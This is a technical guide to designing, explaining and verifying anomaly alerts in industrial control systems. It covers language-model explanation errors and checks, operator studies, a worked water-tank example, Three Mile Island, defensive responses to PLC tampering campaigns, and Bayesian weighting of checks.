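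The models failed to correct wrong answers more often than they abandoned correct ones. When the classifier was right and the model's first answer was wrong, the model's final answer was still wrong in 140 of 295 cases. The model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 15 of 99 cases. Results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the classifier's corrections but kept only 25% of its own correct answers when the classifier disagreed, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the corrections and kept all of its own correct answers. Instructing the models to weigh the two sources did not help, and reminding them of their earlier diagnosis lowered average accuracy to 72.2%.

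At least one of the classifier and the language model was right in 92.8% of cases, so the second opinion contained useful information. Kim chose a classifier that made enough errors to study, and the gain could be smaller with a better one. Still, a system could show the operator both diagnoses when they differ instead of letting the language model decide. An owner who already has a diagnostic tool should compare the combined system with that tool, not with the language model alone.

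### How generated explanations go wrong

Language models sometimes describe equipment that does not exist. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) includes an answer about a gas turbine trip in which the model describes signals such as TNK14HS2_SEL as "tank level and pressure indicators". In the standard numbering of electrical devices, 14 denotes a speed switch, so these signals are probably speed settings and the model probably invented the tank. The mistake is hard for software to catch because the signal names are real.

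A cause can also sound plausible without fitting the data. In Klymenko's test, one model had evidence that a signal had become noisier and wrote that the value might be stuck, although a stuck value has no noise.

An explanation can summarise an alert accurately and still mislead if the alert is wrong. The detectors identified the wrong cause in 26 of Klymenko's incidents, and every explanation that passed his checks repeated the error. Since nearly all of the tank's alerts are false, most explanations of them would also repeat an error.

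Language models can also write explanations that are more certain than the evidence allows. For example, a model might write "The level sensor has failed" when that is only one of four causes that fit the tank's readings. Adding "95% confident" would make the problem worse unless someone had checked such percentages against what technicians later found.

The same input can also produce different answers. Klymenko sent identical requests to one model through two software frameworks, with settings meant to remove randomness, and got the same text for only 206 of 260 incidents. Fu and Gabriel saw more serious variation in an early prototype, where the language model planned its own searches of the plant's control logic. When they repeated a question, the sets of items it retrieved overlapped by 61% on average, so the answers were based on partly different evidence.

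### Checks that a program can make

Ordinary software can catch some of these errors before the operator sees them. It can reject any component that is not in the plant's equipment list. A similar lookup would have caught an error in the simpler version of AXIS, which cited the code T1203 for an attack technique whose code is T1565. Software can also restrict the model's choices. *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) supplied GPT-4o-mini with only the fault, component and action from a structured plant model, and reports that a qualitative review found no invented equipment.

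Klymenko's program shows an explanation only if it passes six tests:

1. The reply has the required format.
2. It gives the cause that the detectors chose.
3. Every number in it appears in the supplied facts, allowing for rounding.
4. The suggested check is on an approved list for that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause.
6. It has at most 80 words.

If an explanation fails or the language model is unavailable, the operator gets a fixed template instead. In Klymenko's tests, the template appeared within 10.3 seconds when the model was unavailable.

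Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed, and the other four failed only because of a missing bracket. Klymenko then rated 50 that had passed and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. Two of the 50 said that a value had been stuck for 40 seconds, but in the facts that number was the time the detectors took to reach a decision. A tank message that swapped the inflow of 2.5 and the outflow of 2.0 would likewise pass the third test. In a safer design, the model writes only the name of a reading, and the program inserts the value and unit.

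An explanation can pass the tests without being informative. The smallest model took 0.23 seconds to respond, but only 14% of its explanations included a measurement from the evidence. The largest model included one in 65% of its explanations and took about 15 seconds. An owner can show the template immediately and replace it when the fuller text is ready.

Each statement can also link to its source, such as a time-stamped reading, a page in a manual or, in the system from Kampourakis and colleagues, a numbered rule. An operator can follow the link to check whether the source supports the statement. But a message can cite the 0.80 m reading correctly and still be wrong about why the reading has stopped changing. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a method with the same limit, in which a language model classifies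 network traffic and cites the parts it relied on. Tests suggest that the cited parts often affected the model's decision, which is evidence that the explanations reflect how the model decided, but not that they are correct about the traffic.

Requiring the model to list rival causes makes it harder for it to present a guess as settled. For the tank, the message would have to include both meter faults and a leak, each with a check that could rule it out. The list should include only causes that fit the evidence. One model in Klymenko's test responded to a single sudden step by listing bias, drift, noise, a stuck value and saturation, so a technician would not know what to check first. The requirement also doesn't guarantee that the list includes the true cause.

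The model should also have the option of answering "cause unknown". Otherwise, every alert comes with a diagnosis, however weak the evidence. Owners should count how often the system gives this answer, because a model can overuse it. One of Klymenko's models, given only the readings, answered "undetermined" for 190 of 260 incidents and was right in only 14 of the 260.

Recommended actions need a separate check, because a model can diagnose an anomaly correctly and still recommend an unsafe action. *ADMITBench* (2026) proposes a common format for evaluating recommended actions.

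### Language models in working plants

Fu and Gabriel describe an assistant that helps staff at two gas power plants investigate alarms and trips (automatic emergency shutdowns). At one plant, it uses a map of the control logic with about 221,000 nodes across seven controllers. Fixed software follows the connections in the map, and a language model running inside the plant interprets the user's question and writes the answer. The assistant cannot send commands to the control system. Component names can be ambiguous (one block name occurs in more than 150 places in a turbine), so when they are, the assistant prompts the user to specify which component they mean.

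Fu and Gabriel compared this design with the prototype that planned its own searches, using 40 questions and three runs of each. The design with fixed searches scored 94% for correctness, compared with 85% for the prototype. It also retrieved the same items every time and cut the median response time from 14.2 to 4.8 seconds. Another language model graded the answers, so the difference between the two scores is more informative than the scores themselves.

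An earlier attempt to build the map failed because it started from a 6,979-page PDF of the control logic. A model that reads images extracted the connections from the PDF, but only 51% of those connections were right. The engineers then pointed the team to a structured export from the software they had used to write the logic.

In a replay of a real trip from October 2025, the assistant used the control logic to identify possible causes of the shutdown, including a mismatch between the commanded and measured positions of a compressor bleed valve. A separate tool checked the readings in the historian and found that this mismatch had occurred. The command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97, so the valve had not moved. Fu and Gabriel do not report whether the assistant makes staff faster or more accurate, because the sites do not allow usage data to leave.

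Honeywell launched a commercial control-room assistant in March after pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies (Honeywell, 2026). *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* (Payne, 2026) reports the company's claim that the assistant predicted alarm incidents an average of five to ten minutes ahead. *Honeywell and TotalEnergies Pilot AI-Assisted Control Room* (Magazine Industry USA) reports that it forecast five potential events at TotalEnergies' site in Port Arthur, Texas, an average of 12 minutes ahead. A buyer would also need to know how many forecasts were false and how often the stated causes were right.

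*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured people's decisions in response to intrusion alerts on drones. Participants decided correctly 62% of the time without explanations, 74% with a dashboard and 71% with a conversational interface. They agreed with the system 74% of the time without explanations, 86% with the dashboard and 89% with the conversational interface. Participants using the conversational interface agreed with the system more often than those using the dashboard but were no more accurate, which may be a sign of overreliance.

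## Writing an alert message an operator can check

People who handle control-system alarms often struggle with the work that follows detection, such as diagnosis, according to interviews with 18 practitioners in Fung, Zeng and Bauer's *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025). The paper also identifies limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology as barriers to using AI. Their earlier poster on the research, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2024), also lists regulatory requirements as a barrier. To build trust, the researchers recommend pilot projects in which staff can try a tool and see how it works.

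An alert worded so that the operator can test its claims against the plant makes diagnosis easier and requires less trust in the vendor.

### What seven practitioners wanted from a ranking

Fung and colleagues tested attribution methods and also asked seven practitioners to rate how useful a ranked list of components would be during an attack, from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The lists varied in length and in error rate, the share of attacks for which the list would omit the manipulated component. The table gives the average ratings, with error rates in brackets.

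| Components shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 components, which cannot omit the right one, scored only 2.43. At an error rate of 20%, participants rated lists of two and ten components the same on average, and at 10% they preferred five components to twenty. They seem to have wanted a short list that is nearly always right, but the study's best combination of methods still had an error rate of about 20% with ten components.

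A study of seven people can establish very little, however. Only one had an operating job, as a supervisor in ground control for unmanned vehicles, and most of the others worked in security. The gap between 2.43 for the full list and 2.86 for ten components at the medium error rate is only three rating points summed over all seven people, so one person could have caused it. The gap between 1.57 and 4.29 is more solid, because at least five of the seven must have rated the more accurate list higher, but a preference for fewer errors is to be expected. The participants also rated hypothetical lists and did not use them to diagnose anything.

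Their comments are more useful for writing a message. Three complained of false alerts that sent staff on "wild goose chases", and two said that alerts lacked the data and context needed to trace a cause. One wanted a list of at most ten sensors with a minimal error rate, but said the right length depends on how much work it takes to test each sensor.

### How operators used explanations

EXPLAIN, a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, studied operators directly. In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a dashboard with eight operators from copper mining and six from paper-pulp production. The dashboard forecast how well the process would perform and scored each sensor's importance to the forecast, a form of attribution. For safety reasons, the sessions took place on site but outside the control room.

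Each operator first explored the explanations while thinking aloud, and then compared them. The researchers then covered a new forecast with paper and asked the operator to predict it from the explanations. They measured satisfaction with interviews and a questionnaire. Only four operators, two from each industry, used the explanations to make their prediction. The others looked at the sensors they normally rely on. All eight mining operators had difficulty because some of those sensors were missing from the dashboard. The paper gives group sizes of seven and six for the prediction task, which do not match its 14 participants.

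Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, analysed the interviews and concluded that importance scores alone were not enough. Most operators did not understand the scores at first glance, although the scores did guide them to sensors worth examining. Operators who knew less about AI often assumed that a sensor scored as important affected the outcome. A few believed that the model could adjust the process, so an alert message should state whether the system has changed anything.

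Five operators at the Boxberg power plant in Germany were more positive. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues showed them an anomaly detection dashboard, and the operators rated sensor contributions the most helpful of its explanations. The difference may come from the task. The scores helped the Boxberg operators decide where to send a colleague to look for a fault, while operators in mining and pulp production were trying to understand a forecast. The Boxberg interviews lasted about 15 minutes each and recorded opinions, so they do not show whether the dashboard helped anyone recognise a false alert.

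The EXPLAIN project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, recommends designing explanations around users' questions. For an anomaly, these include where it comes from, what the signal should have looked like and whether it has happened before. The advice comes mainly from prototypes, though ITEA, the programme behind the project, reports that a partner has commercially launched one of them, for monitoring machine vibration.

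### Two versions of the tank alert

Suppose the level display in the tank example stopped moving at 14:00. At 14:12, the operator might receive this alert:

> Tank 1: level reading false. Anomaly score 8.7 (threshold 7.0).

A message that the operator can check would have more fields. The last column of the table, which would not appear on screen, shows which of the alert's four claims each field helps the operator judge.

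| Field | Text on the screen | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Level has read exactly 0.80 m since 14:00. Inflow 2.5 and outflow 2.0 m³/h. | Abnormality |
| Expected | Level 6.7 cm higher by 14:12 (tolerance 1.7 cm). | Abnormality |
| Rule | Change in level must match inflow minus outflow. | Abnormality |
| Possible causes | False level reading; inflow meter 0.5 m³/h too high; outflow meter 0.5 m³/h too low; leak of 0.5 m³/h. | Source and cause |
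| No data on | Maintenance work; tampering with these three readings. | Cause |
| Past alerts | Last 12 months: 368 of this type. Level reading false in 3. | Source |
| Best check | Measure the level with a tape. At 14:27, expect about 0.95 m if the level reading is false, or 0.80 m if it is right. | Source |
| Time left | Overflow possible from 15:00. | Action |
| Action | Send a technician now. If there is no tape result by 14:45, reduce inflow to 2.0 m³/h. Risk: if the level reading is right, the tank then empties in 2 h 24 min. The system has changed no settings. | Action |

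With the short alert, the operator can confirm little more than that 8.7 is above 7.0. The alert presents a false level reading as the established cause, although three other causes fit the same data, and it gives no deadline. With the longer message, the operator can recalculate the expected rise, send someone to measure the level, and know what each result would mean.

Both versions come from the same detector and readings, so they are equally likely to be right, but the extra fields make it easier for an operator to check.

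### Filling in the fields

The observation should start when the readings first looked wrong, not when the alert went out. The tank's detector waits 12 minutes before sending an alert, so an operator who assumes the level froze at the alert time of 14:12 would expect the overflow 12 minutes too late.

The expected value needs a tolerance, or the operator cannot tell whether a difference of 6.7 cm is large. Operators at Boxberg liked seeing the actual and expected trends together, because their existing screens make them look up a sensor's limits separately. However, the dashboard uses an autoencoder's reconstructed signal as the expected trend, and that signal may move with the faulty reading. Calculating the expected value from a physical rule, such as the mass balance, avoids this problem.

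If no rule is available, this field can list the readings that contributed most to the score. The list should be labelled something like "readings that triggered this alert", because operators may take a label such as "important sensors" to mean causes. Lambert (2025) points out that the root cause may lie outside the period that the detector flagged. The list should also use plain names. Boxberg's dashboard originally showed equipment codes, which experienced operators can read but new field staff may not understand.

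The message should give the size of each error alongside the possible causes, so that the operator can rule some causes out. A similar past event can also help, especially if a maintenance log records what fixed it. Boxberg's dashboard finds such events by comparing how much each signal contributed to the anomaly, but different faults that produce identical readings would look like the same event. A message could mention that the sensor jammed in March, but this is only a reason to check the sensor again.

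The message should state which data the detector lacks, because operators may assume that the system has considered everything. The tank's detector receives no maintenance records, so it cannot rule out that a technician froze the signal during a calibration. It also cannot rule out tampering. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), attackers have been connecting to exposed controllers in American water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026, and the FBI found manipulated data on operators' displays. An attacker with that access might also be able to alter the alert.

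The figures on past alerts should count outcomes that somebody confirmed. Operators at Boxberg worried about "chronic dissenters" who would reject every alert, which would make an agree-or-disagree button a poor source of data. The tank's record could come from tape measurements, with unchecked alerts counted separately. The record should also show which of the alert's claims were right. If many of the 365 other alerts had the same harmless cause, such as a recently cleaned flow meter, the message should name it so that the operator can ask when someone last cleaned the meter.

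An operator who reads that only 3 of 368 alerts were right may start to ignore alerts. Three participants interviewed for *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024) said that false alerts had led them to ignore emails about possible anomalies. Leaving the figure out would not help for long, because crews learn from experience how often alerts are wrong. It is better to show the figure next to the possible harm and a quick check the operator can make.

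The best check is the one whose result differs most between the possible causes. Rechecking the level display is useless because it would show 0.80 m in all four cases. A tape measurement would show whether the level reading is false, but not which of the other three causes is responsible if the reading is correct. The expected result must also allow for the technician's travel time. If the level reading were false, the water would be at about 0.87 m at 14:12, but at about 0.95 m when a technician arrived 15 minutes later.

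A deadline should be a clock time, since "60 minutes left" becomes wrong while the message is on the screen. It should also be the earliest plausible time. The displayed flows imply an overflow at 15:12, but each meter can be wrong by 0.05 cubic metres an hour, so the true time could be from 15:00 to 15:30.

The action field needs the most care, and engineers should approve its contents before the system goes into service. Closing the inlet would prevent an overflow, but if the level reading is right, it could empty the tank in as little as 29 minutes. Reducing the inflow to 2.0 would also stop the rise if the reading is false, and the water would last 2 hours and 24 minutes if the reading is right. Waiting until 14:45 is safe as long as the flow meters are within their tolerance, because the water would be no higher than 1.10 m by that time.

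Reducing the inflow would also help the operator check the level sensor, because the reading would start to fall by about 5.6 mm a minute if the sensor were working and would not move if it were stuck. If the owner can reduce the inflow without disturbing anything upstream, the message could include a recommendation to do so at once. The expected tape readings would then have to change, because they are based on a constant inflow of 2.5.

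### Wording uncertainty

The short alert could be changed from "level reading false" to "level and flow readings disagree", which describes what the detector found. "Level reading may be false" is better than the original, but it still draws attention to one cause.

Words such as "high" and "likely" need a definition that the operator knows. After the Boxberg interviews, Dix and colleagues added a short text summary that describes an anomaly score above the 75th percentile as "very high". If that percentile refers to past anomaly scores, a quarter of those scores would count as "very high", which an operator probably would not assume.

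The EXPLAIN Project guidebook recommends showing uncertainty, for example with confidence intervals. But in the project's own study, some mining and pulp operators misread bands showing the accuracy of past forecasts as limits the process should stay within. Even after the researchers explained the bands, operators generally did not use them to judge the forecast.

A count such as "3 of 368" is harder to mistake for an operating limit than "0.8%", and it also shows how many past alerts the figure is based on. With only three confirmed cases, the long-run share of true alerts could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 600 to 1 in 40. But none of these studies tested counts, so an owner should ask operators to explain the message in their own words before adopting it.

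### Length and layers

The longer tank message has about 150 words. That is reasonable for one alert a day, but too much for a crowded alarm list, where an operator may have only about ten minutes for each alarm. The first layer could be much shorter:

> The level and flow readings for Tank 1 have disagreed since 14:00. The tank could overflow from 15:00. The operator can measure the level with a tape. In the past year, 3 of 368 alerts were true.

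An operator in a hurry may read only the first layer, so that layer must be safe to act on without the rest. This first layer includes the deadline and the check but leaves out the fallback action, which would be unsafe to follow without reading about its risk. It includes the record of past alerts because the operator may have to choose between this alert and others.

Opening the alert would show the full message, and a further layer would hold the trends, the calculation and the detector's scores. Boxberg's operators wanted their dashboard on a separate screen or available on demand, because their existing screens were full. The trends should share one plot, because operators in the mining and pulp study were used to comparing several variables that way, but on the prototype they had to scroll between sensors and remember the values. Operators should also be able to add any sensor they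 normally use, even if the detector doesn't use it.

For the tank, the most useful plot would show the displayed level and the level calculated from the flows. The operator could see at once that the two lines separate at 14:00, when the displayed level stopped rising but the calculated level did not.

### Operators and security analysts

A control-room operator has to keep the process safe and decide whom to call. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, has operators respond to alarms and pass equipment problems to specialists who can diagnose them. The tank message should therefore include the role and phone number of the person who can measure the level, and instructions on when to involve the security team.

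A security analyst needs to know whether someone has interfered with the system. The analyst's version of the tank alert would include recent log-ins to the controller, changes to its program, unusual network connections and any other readings that froze at 14:00. The label "malicious" would not be enough. Nunes, Kayan and colleagues argue in *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems* that such labels are not always informative, and that operators have to weigh the consequences of responding. Taking a network offline to stop an attack can itself be dangerous.

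Each group may miss the significance of evidence that the other would recognise. In *Frontline responders*, Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 20 security professionals who work with control systems, and 18 said they often had to judge whether automated alerts were accurate. Participants said that security staff might mistake a malicious change to a pump's settings for routine work, and that plant staff might not realise that an unexpected outside connection from a control-room display could indicate an attack. Both versions of an alert should therefore share an incident number and link to each other. The analyst could then see that a technician had calibrated the sensor at 14:00, and the operator could see that someone had logged in to the controller a minute earlier.

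The analyst's version needs particular care with times and missing records. Of the 20 professionals, 15 agreed that devices may produce incomplete or inconsistent logs, for example with different time stamps. If the controller's clock is five minutes slow, a log-in at 14:03 would appear to have happened before the level froze. The message should therefore state which clock recorded each time. It should also distinguish "no log-ins found" from "this controller does not record log-ins", because some field devices keep no useful security logs.

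## Checking an alert in the control room

At 14:12 the operator has a message with a deadline, four possible causes and a suggested measurement. The alert is still only 0.9% likely to be true. Two checks on the plant can raise that probability to about 94% or lower it to nearly zero, and the operator has about an hour to make them.

### Automatic protection comes first

Checking an alert should not delay or override an automatic protection system or an emergency procedure. If a high-level switch closes the tank's inlet, the operator leaves it closed and investigates afterwards.

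The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania became serious because operators overrode a protection system. Emergency pumps started automatically and sent about 3,800 litres of water a minute into the reactor's cooling system. About two and a half minutes later, operators began cutting the flow to less than 380 litres a minute, because a level indicator was rising and they had been trained never to let the system fill completely. The system was actually losing water through a stuck valve. The reactor core partially melted down, but would have escaped serious damage if the operators had left the pumps alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* states that the small radioactive releases had no detectable effects on health.

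An alert that flags a protective signal as false needs particular care, because an operator who believes the alert may switch off the protection. It is safer to let the protection act and check the alert while the equipment is shut down.

### The procedure

| Step | In the tank case |
|---|---|
| 1. Note the time left and any safe, reversible action | Overflow is possible from 15:00. Reducing the inflow to 2.0 m³/h would stop any rise and is easy to undo. A technician sets off now. |
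| 2. Restate the claim | "The level display has been wrong since 14:00." |
| 3. Look for a legitimate cause | Read the maintenance log and handover notes. Look for a start-up or a changed setpoint (the target value a controller aims for). |
| 4. Check data quality | See whether time stamps are advancing and whether other readings froze at 14:00. |
| 5. Test the named relation | Recalculate the rise that the flows require. |
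| 6. Seek independent evidence | Ask the technician to read the gauge on the tank. Compare the inflow with the fall in the upstream tank. |
| 7. Compare rival causes | Ask which of the four causes fits every result. |
| 8. Act, escalate or close | Reduce the inflow, call the supervisor or security team, or close the alert. |
| 9. Record the reason | Log each result, its time and who saw it. |

The technician leaves before the operator checks anything else, because the trip takes 15 minutes and the desk checks take about five. The claim should be specific enough for a measurement to contradict it, such as "the level display has been wrong since 14:00", which a gauge reading of 0.80 m would contradict. No gauge reading could contradict "Something is wrong with Tank 1".

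A legitimate cause has to fit the data in detail. Suppose the log shows that someone started filling an empty pipe between the inflow meter and the tank at 14:00. The 100 litres that the tank should have gained by 14:12 would fill about 13 metres of pipe 10 cm wide. But no water would have reached the tank while the pipe was filling, so the tank's level would have dropped by about 5 cm and then recovered. Filling the pipe could therefore explain the level at 14:12, but it could not explain why the displayed level never changed.

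The operator also needs to confirm the cause with a person. A valve in manual mode often means someone is working on it, but Help Net Security describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who switched refrigeration valves to manual and held them open, which destroyed the compressors. The operator should therefore find out who changed the mode and speak to them.

A danger may remain even after the operator confirms what caused the alert. If a technician froze the level signal for a calibration, the alert is correct and the operator can rule out an attack, but the tank is still filling without a working level display. The operator must arrange for someone to watch the water until the signal is back.

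Data quality checks help operators locate a fault. If all three of the tank's readings froze at 14:00, a communication failure is more likely than a jammed sensor. If the controller's own panel shows 0.87 m while the control room shows 0.80 m, the error lies somewhere between the two. If both show 0.80 m, the sensor or controller may be at fault, or the reading may be right.

Recalculating the mass balance can expose a mistake in the software, such as an outdated tank area. It cannot show which instrument is wrong.

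The operator should close only the claim that the evidence has settled. If the gauge on the tank reads 0.80 m, the level display is probably right, but half a cubic metre an hour is still unaccounted for. A useful record would be "Level display correct, gauge 0.80 m at 14:27. Imbalance unexplained, maintenance to check inflow meter and look for a leak." An entry that reads only "false alarm" omits the possible leak and doesn't show whether the operator measured anything.

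### Tracing evidence back to its source

An operator can judge whether evidence is independent of an alert by tracing the evidence from the screen or phone call back to the original physical measurement. The path may include instruments, controllers, networks and software. If it shares any of these with the path of the readings that triggered the alert, a single fault or intruder could affect both the evidence and the readings.

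| Evidence | Path | Shared with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Level on a second control-room screen | Level sensor, controller, network | Everything |
| Written explanation of the alert | Alert readings, detector | Everything |
| Level on the controller's own panel | Level sensor, controller | Sensor and controller |
| Fall in the upstream tank | Another sensor, network | Network, perhaps the controller |
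| Gauge on the tank, reported by phone | Float in the water, technician | Nothing |

How independent the evidence is depends on the suspected cause. The upstream tank has its own sensor, so its level is good evidence for checking whether the sensor on Tank 1 is jammed. But an intruder who can alter any number on the control-room display could falsify both tanks' levels, so the upstream level is poor evidence if the operator suspects such an intruder.

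People can also make a check less independent. A technician who hears that the gauge should read 0.95 m may round an unclear reading towards that figure, so the operator should ask for the reading without giving the expected value.

At Three Mile Island, the operators misunderstood what one of their indicators measured. A relief valve opened as intended when the pressure rose, but it stuck open when it should have closed 13 seconds into the accident. The operators assumed that the valve had shut because an indicator light showed that the electric power used to open it had gone off. The light did not measure the valve's position. The Institution of Chemical Engineers lists the lack of a position indicator among the accident's failings and notes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for the valve's position.

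The light would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and it should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether the valve had closed.

The operators had better evidence that the valve was open. The temperature in the drain pipe beyond it reached about 140°C, and an emergency procedure listed 93°C as a sign of an open valve. But the pipe had been hot for weeks, which the operators blamed on a small leak from the relief valve or another valve. They thought the extra heat came from the valve opening briefly. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building. The operators, who faced more than 100 other alarms, did not connect it with the valve.

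Operators stopped the loss of coolant by closing a backup valve 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened, and the pressure then began to rise. One operator gave differing accounts of the decision, including that the crew could think of nothing else to do. Closing the backup valve early would have been reversible and would also have tested whether the relief valve was open, so it helps to look for such actions at the start of a check.

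### When the display is false

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while operators saw normal readings. Comparing screens would have revealed nothing unusual, and neither would an anomaly detector using the same data. The broken centrifuges were independent evidence that something was wrong, but a separate instrument measuring speed or vibration could have provided such evidence earlier.

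The calculations used to check an alert can also be wrong. Help Net Security describes fast16, a sabotage tool with components dating from 2005, which corrupted the output of engineering simulation software without any visible sign. An engineer who checks an alert with a simulation should work out at least one of the simulation's results by hand.

*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the attacks that altered displays at American water, energy and government facilities. The FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and others first published this joint advisory on 7 April. The agencies attribute the attacks to a group affiliated with Iran and report that some victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss.

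More dangerously, according to the FBI's update of 22 July, changes to controllers' programs had disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without any warning to operators. At one site, the altered program kept the logic that later parts of the process needed but overrode instructions that maintained safe operating limits. An operator there could have seen no alarms and a process that appeared to be working.

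ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by the security company Palo Alto Networks into an Iranian-linked group. In 2023 the group put slogans on operators' screens, which operators notice immediately. It has since moved on to faking the values operators see, and they may never notice a false value if it is plausible.

If operators suspect this kind of tampering, they should not treat the absence of alarms as evidence of safety or assume that a shutdown programmed into the controller will work. For the tank, the technician should check the water level directly and stay near the inlet valve. The security team and control engineers can then make the checks in the FBI's update:

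- Compare the program running in each controller with a copy known to be good.
- Verify that a backup contains no malicious logic before restoring it.
- Review the logs and settings of connected devices, including displays and workstations.
- Check the program before turning a controller's physical switch to "run". This position blocks remote changes, but it also locks in whatever program is already there.

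These checks could easily take longer than the hour before the tank overflows, so the operator has to control the level using physical measurements in the meantime.

A separate series of attacks began in late July. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint notice with the Environmental Protection Agency, reports incidents at water utilities in at least seven states. Operators lost their view of equipment and sometimes control of it, and effects included flooding and loss of pressure. CISA (2026) adds that the attacks led to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, investigators had not publicly attributed the attacks, so these incidents should not be counted in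 the Iranian-affiliated campaign.

In one of the July attacks, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, noticed that the city's water tower needed water but the well was not running, according to MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026). Checking this process invariant requires no software. For a time, the city could supply its roughly 1,700 residents only with the water in the tower (Fortune, 2026). Workers restored the flow in a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. The stored water gave them time to do this. The FBI notice advises owners to practise manual operation, since staff may need it immediately after an attack.

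### How much each check adds

The technician reaches the tank at 14:27 and reads about 0.95 m on the gauge, while the control-room display still shows 0.80 m. Suppose the gauge and the display disagree in 95% of cases where the displayed level is wrong, and that a sticking float or a misreading makes them disagree in 1% of cases where it is right. A disagreement is then 95 times as likely if the alert is true as if it is false.

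The operator also checks the upstream tank, which supplies the inflow. It has a cross-section of 3 square metres, and its inlet is closed. Its level should fall by 16.7 cm in 12 minutes if the true flow is 2.5 cubic metres an hour, or by 13.3 cm if the flow is 2.0. The historian shows a fall of about 16.7 cm, which supports the inflow reading. Suppose this result occurs in 80% of cases where Tank 1's level reading is wrong and 4% of cases where it is right.

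Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn:

| Evidence | If level reading is false | If level reading is right | Likelihood ratio | Odds that it is false | Probability that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert alone | – | – | – | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| Gauge disagrees with display | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.855 | 46% |
| Upstream tank supports inflow | 80% | 4% | 20 | 17.1 | 94% |

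The numbers in this example are invented, and an owner would have to estimate real ones from past checks, but the example shows why a good gauge may not be enough. Of 10,000 such alerts, about 90 are true and 9,910 are false. The gauge disagrees with the display in about 86 of the true cases and 99 of the false ones, so after a disagreement the probability that the alert is true is only 46%. The gauge's false disagreements affect this probability most. If the gauge wrongly disagreed 2% of the time instead of 1%, the probability would fall to 30%.

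The 4% figure for the upstream tank is right only if nearly all of Tank 1's false alerts come from an inflow meter that reads high. If half came from leaks or the outflow meter, the inflow reading would be right in those cases, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to about 2. An owner therefore needs to know what usually causes false alerts before deciding how much a check is worth.

Other combinations of results lead to different conclusions:

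| Gauge on the tank | Upstream tank | Probability that level reading is false | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with display | Supports inflow | 94% | Level sensor and its signal |
| Disagrees with display | Contradicts inflow | 15% | Gauge, using a tape |
| Agrees with display | Supports inflow | 0.9% | Leak or outflow meter |
| Agrees with display | Contradicts inflow | 0.01% | Inflow meter |

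When the gauge agrees with the display and data from the upstream tank support the inflow reading, the probability returns to 0.9%, but a leak or a faulty outflow meter is now the most likely explanation.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the checks are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the level reading is false, the result of one check does not change the probability of the other. A second technician reading the same gauge would break this condition. If half of the gauge's false disagreements come from misreading and half from a sticking float, a second person would probably correct a misreading but would see the same stuck float. The second reading therefore has a ratio of only about 2 and raises the probability from 46% to 63%, whereas counting it as another factor of 95 would wrongly give 99%. A tape measurement would add more because it does not depend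 on the float.

An intruder who can alter the display could make the upstream tank appear to support the inflow reading. If tampering is a serious possibility, the operator should give the upstream result little weight and stay close to the 46% from the gauge.

The starting figure of 0.9% is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 4.8%. Across that range, the probability would be between 2% and 83% after the gauge reading, and between 28% and 99% after both checks. The 94% figure is therefore only a rough estimate, but even a 28% probability may justify action.

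### When to act before the answer is certain

Let *p* be the probability that the alert is true, *C* the cost of acting on a false alert, and *L* the loss that the action avoids if the alert is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is better when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If an overflow would cost 20 times as much as closing the inlet needlessly, the threshold for closing it is a probability of 1/21, or about 4.8%. The alert alone gives a probability of only 0.9%, which is too low to justify closing the inlet. The gauge reading raises the probability to 46%, so the operator can close the inlet without waiting for near certainty.

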